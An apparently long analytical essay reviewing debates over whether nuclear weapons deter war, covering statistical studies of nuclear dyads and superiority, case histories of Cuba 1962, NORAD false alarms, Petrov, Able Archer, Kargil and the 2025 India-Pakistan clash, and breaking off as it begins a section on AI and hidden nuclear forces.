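Internal documents are better evidence of motives than published strategy, because officials wrote them for each other and not to impress Moscow or voters. But Green's all come from the American government. Avey reviews four critical books, including one by Francis Gavin, and American behaviour is prominent in all of them. Gavin concedes that deterrence theory explains other nuclear states much better than it explains the United States. Britain and France have behaved more as Jervis expected. Only the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built forces on the American scale.

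The archives refute the claim that mutual vulnerability always ends competition. But the American case may be unusual because of Washington's promises to defend its allies, so other nuclear states may not compete as hard as the United States did.

### What the thesis's defenders answer

In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of Lieber and Press's book, Craig and Amadae (2021) object that the book treats a policy's persistence as proof that it had sound strategic reasons, and so rules out other explanations in advance. The United States refused to recognise Communist China for thirty years and fought for a decade to save South Vietnam. Officials defended both policies as strategic necessities before the country abandoned them. A nuclear build-up could also last for decades because it provides jobs, budgets and influence, though Craig and Amadae don't claim to have shown that this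 happened.

They also distinguish military planners from political leaders. American officers drew up plans to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War. But in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, presidents made major concessions to avoid fighting, even though the American lead was enormous, and after Cuba the two governments avoided direct confrontations. This is a better argument than the one about persistence, because Jervis's predictions were mainly about what leaders would do when war was possible.

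The 1970s are harder for both sides to explain. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which moved American strategy further towards fighting a nuclear war rather than only deterring one. Craig and Amadae, citing Green, attribute the change to a new American reading of Soviet doctrine and civil defence rather than to a new Soviet weapon. That weakens the view that technology left Washington no choice. It doesn't support Jervis's prediction either, because leaders who could have stopped competing chose to continue.

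According to Tannenwald, Jervis thought that states behaved this way because officials went on applying ideas from before 1945, a habit he called "conventionalization". Some wanted superiority only because they believed that Moscow believed in it. This explanation may well be true, but it turns the thesis into advice about how states should behave. If leaders can misunderstand mutual vulnerability for decades, the thesis is of little use for predicting what they will do next.

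Lieber and Press also point out that states without the bomb have attacked states that had it. China fought American troops in Korea, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. Craig and Amadae reply that the thesis concerns major wars between two nuclear powers, which these were not. They are right about the thesis, but the cases show that having the bomb does not protect a state from every attack.

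### Inadvertent escalation as a brake on war

All the critics Avey discusses accept that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. But if those states still compete over arms, allies and territory, it isn't obvious why war has become less likely. Avey attributes this to fear of inadvertent escalation, a term he extends beyond Posen's case to cover accidents, false alarms and unauthorised launches.

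If leaders had perfect control of their forces, a conventional war would look safe, as the stability-instability paradox implies. At a National Security Council meeting in May 1958, Eisenhower mentioned a version of this idea, a remark that mutual deterrence was an umbrella for small wars, but he was sceptical. Avey argues that leaders hold back because they might lose control once the fighting starts.

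The critics' own evidence supports this. A government that doubts whether its weapons would survive will put them on alert in a crisis and move them out of their bases. One that fears a conventional defeat will prepare options for limited nuclear use. Both measures make the weapons easier to fire, including by mistake. As states compete more seriously, their leaders have more to fear when war seems close.

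Green asks why irrational escalation, if it is a real danger in war, doesn't also threaten deterrence in peacetime. The argument also depends on leaders lacking full control of their forces but having enough to stop in time. Avey replies that the danger changes. Few leaders know their own nuclear procedures in detail before a crisis. During one, their orders begin to have effects they didn't expect, and their fear grows as they learn more.

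He applies this to the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan fought although both had nuclear weapons. He argues that the war could happen because the risk of losing control was low, given where the fighting took place, how India commanded its forces, and the clear limits and lines of communication between the two governments. India then chose not to widen the war, partly because Pakistan might have given local commanders authority over nuclear weapons.

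The account fits Kargil, but it could fit almost any case unless someone measures leaders' fear before knowing the outcome. Otherwise, peace can always be attributed to high fear and war to low fear. Avey presents the account as provisional. If he is right, it poses a problem for crisis stability, because the alerts that frighten leaders into caution also raise the chance of an accident and make an attack look imminent to the other side.

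### Counting wars between nuclear pairs

Statistical studies try to separate the effect of the bomb from everything else that prevents war. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, only one, or neither had nuclear weapons. It used a large data set with one observation per pair per year and controlled for other influences on conflict. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons. When both did, the odds of war were much lower, although smaller conflicts continued.

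*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) reported that earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight. That reduction is too large to be believable. If an ordinary pair of states went to war once in 5,000 years (an illustrative figure), a nuclear-armed pair would do so once in 13.5 billion years, roughly the age of the universe.

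Bell and Miller (2013) reran the original code and traced the number to a computational error. Statisticians call the underlying problem separation. If no nuclear pair in the data ever went to war, there is no finite best estimate of how much the bomb reduces the risk of war, because a larger reduction always fits the data slightly better. The software stops somewhere and prints a number, which can look precise.

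Their reanalysis used a method that penalises extreme estimates. The result then depended on whether Kargil counted as a war. The standard threshold is a thousand battle deaths, and a difference of about a hundred deaths determined whether Kargil met it. With Kargil excluded, pairs without nuclear weapons were 1.6 times as likely to fight as nuclear pairs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 30. With Kargil included, pairs without nuclear weapons were about half as likely to fight, with an interval from 0.08 to 3. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no difference.

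The reanalysis refuted the claim that statistics had shown nuclear weapons to make war almost impossible. It did not show that the bomb has no effect on war, because the intervals are far too wide. Without Kargil, the data are compatible with the bomb cutting the odds of war by a factor of thirty or raising them elevenfold. Bell and Miller suggest other reasons why nuclear pairs rarely fight, such as how damaging any war between great powers would be and the distance between most of them. They allow that the bomb may still deter wars of conquest.

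The range is wide because there are few cases. The nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, while the 193 members of the United Nations make more than 18,000. Most of the 36 provide no evidence about deterrence because the two states, like Britain and France, would be unlikely to fight even without nuclear weapons. The useful evidence comes from a handful of rivalries, and adding thousands of other pairs to the data set doesn't increase their number.

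The same studies disagree about smaller conflicts. Bell and Miller found that two nuclear-armed states were neither more nor less prone to them, after accounting for how often the pair had clashed before getting the bomb. This adjustment matters most for India and Pakistan, which had already fought three wars. Nuclear-armed states got into more low-level conflict with non-nuclear ones. These new disputes were often with states they had not fought before, so Bell and Miller concluded that the bomb had widened the nuclear states' interests. They saw little sign that these states were relying on the bomb for protection while pursuing old disputes with stronger opponents.

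Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that this last result depended on including every pair of states in the world and on using statistical models that pool the pairs despite large differences between them. Other ways of handling those differences weakened the emboldening effect, and Suh reported robust evidence of deterrence. These figures therefore neither confirm nor refute Waltz's optimism about new nuclear states.

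Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because the data left out indirect conflict, such as arming a rival's enemy. The Soviet Union did this in Vietnam, and the United States did it in Afghanistan. After adding a measure of indirect conflict, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. This fits the idea that the bomb diverted some conflict to other countries but doesn't prove it, because two superpowers with worldwide interests might have backed opposite sides in foreign wars even without nuclear weapons.

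### Does the larger arsenal win the dispute?

Jervis expected the number of weapons to matter little once both sides could retaliate. The opposing view is that a favourable balance reduces a state's expected losses in a nuclear war, which could help it in a contest of nerve. Suh (2022), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, calls this the nuclear competition school. In the earlier example of brinkmanship over a city, the state that should give way at a 1 per cent risk of war could hold out until about 2 per cent if a larger arsenal let it halve its losses by destroying some enemy weapons before launch.

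Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, analyzed 52 observations of crises between nuclear-armed states. States with more warheads than their opponents were more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and whether a state had a second-strike capability.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear weapons are poor tools for *compellence*, which means using a threat to make an opponent change what it is doing, such as occupying an island. Warning the opponent not to invade in the first place would be deterrence. A compellent threat tends to work if the state making it could simply seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons help with neither, since using them would ruin the territory and make the attacker an outcast. In a data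 set of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, those from nuclear states succeeded no more often than the rest.

In the public debate that followed, Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out in Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that the 52 observations came from only 20 crises. Some crises involved several pairs of states, and each pair appears twice, once from each side. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, counts as both an American victory and a Soviet defeat, which records the same outcome twice. Treating the two records as independent would make the margin of error look about 30 per cent smaller, which can be enough to make a weak result look significant.

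Higgins and colleagues reran the analysis in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the advantage of superiority disappeared under other reasonable codings and models. Having an assured second strike predicted winning better than superiority did. Jervis would have expected something close to this result, but it comes from the same 20 crises and deserves the same caution.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as winning. Kroenig counts the Cuban missile crisis as a success for the stronger side, while Craig and Amadae argue that the stronger side made major concessions because it feared war. Both descriptions are partly true, since each government got something it wanted. Because the sample is small, a few doubtful codings can decide the result.

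The studies also measure different things. Kroenig looks only at crises in which both sides had the bomb, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look at threats of all kinds, many of them from before the bomb existed. Nuclear weapons could be nearly useless for blackmailing a weaker country and still help a little in a crisis between two nuclear powers. Bell and Macdonald (2019) make a related point in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*. If crises differ in whether they give a side reasons to use nuclear weapons first and in whether leaders can control escalation, superiority may have no single effect, and the estimate will depend on which crises a researcher includes.

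### States choose their crises

A deeper problem is that governments decide whether to enter a crisis. Imagine 100 disputes between a stronger and a weaker nuclear state. In 80 of them, the weaker government looks at the nuclear balance, expects to lose and gives way before a crisis begins. In the other 20, it cares enough to resist, and it wins half the time. A data set of crises would contain only those 20 and would suggest that superiority made no difference, even though it decided the other 80.

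Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think that both camps have neglected this. They divide nuclear threats into those that grow out of a crisis the target could have avoided and those that take the target by surprise. Threats of the first kind should sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, with no clear relation to the arsenals, because badly mismatched opponents will already have avoided the crisis. Arsenals should matter more in the second kind, because the target could not consider them beforehand. An earlier draft, Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that 30 per cent of nuclear compellent threats succeeded, broadly under the conditions the theory expects.

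That figure shows that nuclear compellence sometimes works, but not how much the bomb contributed, because some of those targets might also have given in to a conventional threat. The selection argument also limits Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding, although they tried to correct for selection. If the weakest opponents concede before anyone makes a threat, a list of threats will understate what nuclear weapons achieve.

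Jervis also expected conventional forces to matter little between nuclear rivals. *Threading the Needle* describes a form of conventional coercion that would contradict him, though it gives nuclear superiority only a small role in such bargaining. But the target can respond by preparing to use nuclear weapons early, which forces the challenger to use less force. Opportunities for such coercion should therefore be rare, so Jervis's prediction has exceptions but is still roughly right in practice.

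The dispute has returned to policy debate since New START expired. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, accuse advocates of superiority of treating weapons built to prevent a catastrophe as if they could also extract political concessions. They are right to distinguish deterrence from compellence, and the evidence that superiority helps with compellence is weak. It is much harder to say whether superiority would reduce the damage in a nuclear war, because every claim about that rests on calculation.

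### Which predictions hold up

The prediction that nuclear rivals would avoid major war has held up best. No two nuclear-armed states have fought one, and the fighting between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025 stayed limited. Statistics can't establish that the bomb is the reason, since trade, changing norms and the Cold War's division of the world into two blocs may all have contributed. But evidence that leaders feared escalation makes it likely that the bomb played some part.

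The prediction that crises would be rare fits only some rivalries. Washington and Moscow had few direct confrontations after 1962. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists crises between India and Pakistan after the Kargil conflict in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, or about one every five years. Nuclear weapons have also caused some crises. In the book that Avey reviews, Gavin argues that the most dangerous crises of the Cold War arose because nuclear weapons existed.

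The status quo has been easier to defend than to overturn, as Jervis expected. Tannenwald notes the argument that Pakistan has failed to take Indian-held Kashmir despite its nuclear arsenal, which fits the poor record of nuclear compellence.

The predictions about arms racing, allies and territory have failed for the most powerful states. The United States left the treaty that limited missile defences and still maintains alliances around the world. Russia fought for territory in Ukraine. Smaller nuclear powers have often shown more restraint, so the failure may reflect a state's aims as much as the weapons themselves.

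The evidence on numerical superiority is the least settled. Nobody has reliably shown that it wins crises, but governments have kept seeking it, and that is enough to affect crisis stability. Weapons that might limit damage in a war might also destroy an opponent's forces, so the opponent has to plan for that. Lieber and Press think that better accuracy, sensors, data processing and AI are now eroding the mutual vulnerability on which the thesis depends. Craig and Amadae accept for the sake of argument that the United States may soon be able to win a nuclear war, but insist that pursuing this would be a choice and that China would respond by building up its own forces. China has since enlarged its arsenal, though that alone doesn't show whether it was reacting to American weapons.

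## Case histories of nuclear crises and false alarms

To judge how close a nuclear crisis came to war, historians have to reconstruct what people knew at the time, what they feared and how many minutes they had to act. Statistics on who won crises can't show this. Governments kept much of the evidence secret for decades. Some famous near-misses now look less dangerous, and others look dangerous for a different reason.

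### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while he and a small group of advisers argued about what to do. At first, many of them wanted to bomb the sites. After more time to consider the consequences, Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to turn his ships around before anyone fired.

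American intelligence never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Neither the group nor the commanders who recommended an invasion knew that the warheads were there, or that some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against a landing.

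On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, both leaders partly lost control of events. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

That night the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced near American warships because its batteries had run down. It was one of four diesel submarines in the area, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns had worsened conditions on board (National Security Archive, 2012). The American ships used practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface, a procedure that Kennedy had discussed with his advisers.

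Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard. In his only public talk about that night, translated by the National Security Archive (2022), he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and firing more than 300 cannon shells. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed up, was blinded and could not tell what was happening. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, Savitsky thought war had started. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

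The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* gives a different version, in which Arkhipov objected that the condition for firing the torpedo, a ruptured hull, had not occurred. Arkhipov never mentioned his part in the episode, and none of the other men who described the exchange on the tower had seen it. The accounts agree that Savitsky mistook harassment for an attack, but they cannot establish that he would have fired if the stairway had been clear.

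The crisis ended the next day, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a public American pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Savitsky had a couple of minutes to decide and no way to reach Moscow, while Kennedy and Khrushchev had almost two weeks to reach their agreement.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software for testing the computers had somehow sent a simulated attack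 to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Crews in the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. In his explanation for President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed the contradiction within a minute and judged the alarm false in less than six minutes (forwarded in a memo by Odom, 1979, in *NORAD False Alarm*). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the delay at eight minutes.

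Brown also assured Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. However, Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown's memo is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident and had access to the records, although he had a reason to reassure Carter.

Sources disagree about the date of one false alarm from these years. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was asleep when his military assistant, William Odom, telephoned at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles on the way. Odom called again and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates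 it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the alarm that day began at about 2:25 in the morning in Washington and lasted long enough for three calls.

Pavel Podvig, an arms control researcher, pieced together the June alarm on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The official records disagree on some details, but the sequence was roughly this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
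| 02:25 | Screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) show 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 02:31 | SAC's screens show 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | A screen at the Pentagon shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president |
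| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The cause was a faulty computer chip costing less than fifty cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the lines were working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Podvig focuses mainly on the half hour after 02:28. Officers could see the satellite and radar data, and by the Senate's account all the command posts were convinced that the numbers were wrong. They still escalated to a more serious conference. The Senate investigators explained this as a way of closing the incident formally, which Podvig finds too generous. The fault returned on 6 June, after NORAD returned its computers to the earlier configuration to reproduce it. SAC again sent its crews to their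 aircraft and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little when that person is following a checklist with no instructions for a display that nobody trusts.

The episode also shows some restraint, since starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse and nobody took a step that couldn't easily be undone. But the officers had a second source of information. If their only source had been a computer's assessment, and NORAD couldn't explain how the computer had reached it, a telephone call might not have settled anything.

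### Petrov and the satellite alarm of September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when Soviet satellites indicated an American missile launch, then four more. Relations with Washington were very bad. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet ones (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

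Petrov knew the warning system unusually well. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining its programs, and the Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles. Physics Today recounts that he also distrusted the satellites and that the more reliable ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He reported a malfunction, and investigators later decided that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

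Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig had already disputed this version in a 2022 article on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, arguing that it assumes a Soviet policy of launch on warning. He says the Soviet Union had instead organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, though he adds that the full story is more complicated. Podvig's argument is stronger because he considers what would have happened after Petrov's report. If Petrov had passed the alarm up, anxious leaders could still have put forces on alert, which American intelligence might have noticed.

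Petrov's reasoning worked because the false attack was small. It would not have helped in November 1979 or June 1980, when the screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles and only the independent sensors revealed the error. A small number also doesn't prove that an alarm is false. On 3 October 1979 Odom had received another early-morning call, about a single missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon. One missile could have been an attempt to kill the leadership before a larger attack. Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

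### Able Archer and the VRYAN program

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual command exercise to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists features that were new that year, including release procedures and aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The larger series of manoeuvres had also included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers.

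The Soviet Union made more than 36 intelligence flights. It moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them. It also grounded its other aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many as possible ready for combat.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw only part of this. On 5 November he read that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany were on heightened alert. His commander asked whether to raise the real alert level of American forces, and Perroots advised against it because there was too little evidence. A message dated 2 December reported that another Soviet air army had prepared for immediate use of nuclear weapons. In a memo quoted in a note to the American official history, posted by the National Security Archive, Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known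 then what he found out later. His restraint may therefore have depended partly on incomplete intelligence.

American analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 a board of presidential advisers, prompted by Perroots, called that judgement overconfident and thought the Able Archer exercise might have put relations on a "hair trigger". In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles agrees with the 1984 analysts and traces most of the case for a near-miss to a single source, the KGB officer and British agent Oleg Gordievsky. Historians who have used the archives of the Soviet Union's allies find much less alarm. In their memoirs, Soviet officials don't mention the exercise, and they name the shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the most dangerous moment of the period.

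VRYAN, sometimes shortened to RYaN, is central to this dispute. The name is a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It refers both to a Soviet effort to detect preparations for such an attack and to a computer program begun in 1979, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The program compared Soviet and American power using some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including reports from agents abroad. Soviet planners feared that Washington might attack if it got far enough ahead. By 1984 the program put Soviet power at only 45 per cent of American power. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the 1990 board's finding that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the scare.

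Moscow told its officers in London to look for signs of an attack, and Gordievsky said that their reports reinforced the fears that had prompted the request. A computer could give such reports a precise-looking weight without making them more reliable. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, doubted that the Soviets could get such a computer system to work.

Miles argues that in November 1983 the effort was still a research project and far from operational. If so, it can't have raised the alarm over Able Archer, which weakens much of the near-miss story but doesn't account for the armed aircraft in East Germany. The two sides partly describe different people. Soviet air commanders seem to have prepared for a possible attack, while there is no good evidence that the political leadership considered striking first. The National Security Archive (2018), which considers the scare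 real, also finds no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. The KGB's own archives remain closed.

Miles points out that cases of this kind are so few that reinterpreting one changes the general picture. He lists Kroenig's statistical study of nuclear superiority among the works that cite Able Archer as evidence.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

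The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase that links the Russian president to the nuclear command system. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. The Cold War was over, relations were fairly good and a single rocket was an odd way to begin an attack, so it is hard to accept the claim in some accounts that this was the closest approach to nuclear war since Cuba. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and sceptics suspect that he was glad of a distraction from the war in Chechnya. Still, the episode shows that a failure to forward a letter can cause an alarm that reaches a head of state.

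### Kargil and the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to recover them but ordered its air force not to cross the line. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on 4 July and agreed to withdraw the troops.

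Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Bill Clinton, later wrote that during the 1999 Kargil conflict American intelligence saw signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons, and that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif seemed surprised when Clinton told him. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the Pakistani army, denied that Pakistan had made such preparations and wrote that its nuclear forces were not yet operational. Riedel's account suggests that Sharif didn't know what his own nuclear forces were doing. If Musharraf was right, Clinton believed the risk was much higher than it was when he acted.

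The fighting in May 2025 was shorter, but it reached much deeper into both countries. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir in April, India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft in a battle fought largely at long range, though the number is still disputed. Both sides then sent large numbers of drones across the border, which let them keep attacking without risking pilots.

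On 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan struck back at Indian bases and indicated that its nuclear command authority would meet, but the defence minister later said no meeting had taken place. A ceasefire followed that afternoon. Washington took credit for it, while India said the two armies had arranged it directly.

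Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in an interview that July that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He may have been exaggerating, but a fast cruise missile from India could reach the base in a few minutes. This is an example of Posen's inadvertent escalation, because India had military reasons to hit an air base but Pakistan had reasons to wonder whether the target was its nuclear command. Accidents add to the problem, as in March 2022, when India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and Pakistan waited for an explanation.

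Fabricated pictures and video also spread during the fighting. One AI-altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real. An AI-generated image showed a cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins. People also passed off video game footage as combat. Neither government has said that a fake affected a military decision, and commanders had their own radars and pilots' reports. The more plausible danger was that false reports of victories and atrocities could, within hours, make it politically harder for a government to stop fighting.

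### Nuclear signalling over Ukraine

Russia has tried to exploit the fear of escalation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) names Putin and former president Dmitry Medvedev among the officials who have threatened nuclear use over Ukraine. Three days after the February 2022 invasion, Putin announced a "special regime of combat duty" for Russia's deterrent forces. American officials saw little change in those forces and did not change the US alert level.

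U.S. officials were more worried in autumn 2022, when Ukraine threatened to cut off Russian troops around the city of Kherson and they feared Putin might use a small nuclear weapon to prevent a rout. The United States warned Russia privately, and the leaders of China and India spoke publicly against nuclear use. Russia withdrew from Kherson in November. Outsiders can't tell whether the warnings changed Putin's mind or he had never intended to use a weapon.

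Russia's nuclear threats probably helped to keep NATO troops out of the war and slowed some deliveries of weapons. They didn't stop Ukraine's supporters from eventually sending tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft, which fits the poor record of nuclear compellence. In November 2024 Russia loosened its declared conditions for nuclear use and, two days later, fired a new nuclear-capable missile, carrying no nuclear warheads, at the city of Dnipro. It notified Washington about half an hour beforehand, evidently to keep a launch meant to frighten its opponents from being mistaken for a nuclear attack.

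Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces as part of its conventional war. Its drones damaged an early-warning radar in May 2024. In June 2025, drones launched from trucks inside Russia destroyed long-range bombers of a type that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This suggests that such attacks don't automatically lead to nuclear escalation, at least when the attacker has no nuclear weapons and most of the victim's forces survive.

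The NPT conference deadlocked in May 2026 over the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Those attacks are a poor guide to first-strike pressure between nuclear-armed rivals, because Iran had no nuclear weapons that it could fire or lose in an attack.

### Normal accidents or working safeguards?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these *normal accidents*. They happen where the parts of a system interact in ways nobody foresaw and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The opposing view is that organisations can make dangerous technologies very reliable by using backup systems, training people and learning from mistakes.

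Brown took an optimistic view of the November 1979 alarm, telling Carter that the backup sensors had worked, people had used good judgement and the system had corrected its errors before they could spread. After the 1980 alarms he warned that another malfunction might someday cause another alert, but he still trusted people to prevent anything irreversible. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* summarises Sagan's reply that the same faults could have had worse results if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if a political crisis had already made officers nervous. Sagan also thought that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking whether they had designed the system badly.

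Brown's evidence shows that the safeguards could handle one failure at a time. It doesn't answer Sagan's worry about two failures at once, such as a faulty display during a real missile test. But Sagan's view is hard to refute, because an alarm that ends harmlessly can count either as a success for the safeguards or as a lucky escape.

The two readings differ more clearly on whether organisations learn. The record is mixed but favours Sagan. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and it changed the format of the faulty message. But that message had itself been meant to make the system more dependable. False missiles had also appeared briefly on screens on 28 May, and the investigation that followed did not prevent the June alarms. Before June 1980, NORAD had not recorded computer errors of this kind, although it thought they happened two or three times a year. American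 intelligence agencies had reassessed the Able Archer scare by 1988, but they did so quietly and only because new intelligence forced them to, according to Jones and colleagues.

The cases show that a captain can mistake a signal for an attack, that officers can keep following a procedure they no longer believe in, and that an exercise can cause a real alert. They don't show how often such events would lead to war. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about possible missile launches, of which fewer than 100 a year concerned a potential threat to North America. None led to an American launch, but nearly all took place when nobody expected a war, so they don't show how likely a launch would be in a crisis.

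Air accident investigators can compare near-misses with crashes to see which precautions made the difference, but historians of nuclear crises have only near-misses to study. In every case they have, the safeguards held or were never needed, and there is no case of a weakness that led to war. This survivorship bias can lead historians to credit the people involved, such as Arkhipov, Petrov or Perroots, for outcomes that might have been the same without them.

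Secrecy also skews the sample. The officers of B-59 kept their story quiet for decades, and most of the detailed evidence on false alarms comes from American files. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have published nothing comparable about their warning systems and nuclear forces.

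## Engineering estimates of whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

The officers who handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could risk waiting, partly because American submarines would have survived a real attack. If AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, waiting would be more dangerous. Published engineering estimates give a rough idea of whether AI could find them, though the best data on sensors and submarine noise are secret.

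Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that an attacker could prevent a rival's second strike in three ways. It could find and destroy every weapon, disable the command networks that would order retaliation, or shoot down whatever missiles survived. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help with each but doubt that it will make any of them reliable.

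### Finding a missile truck

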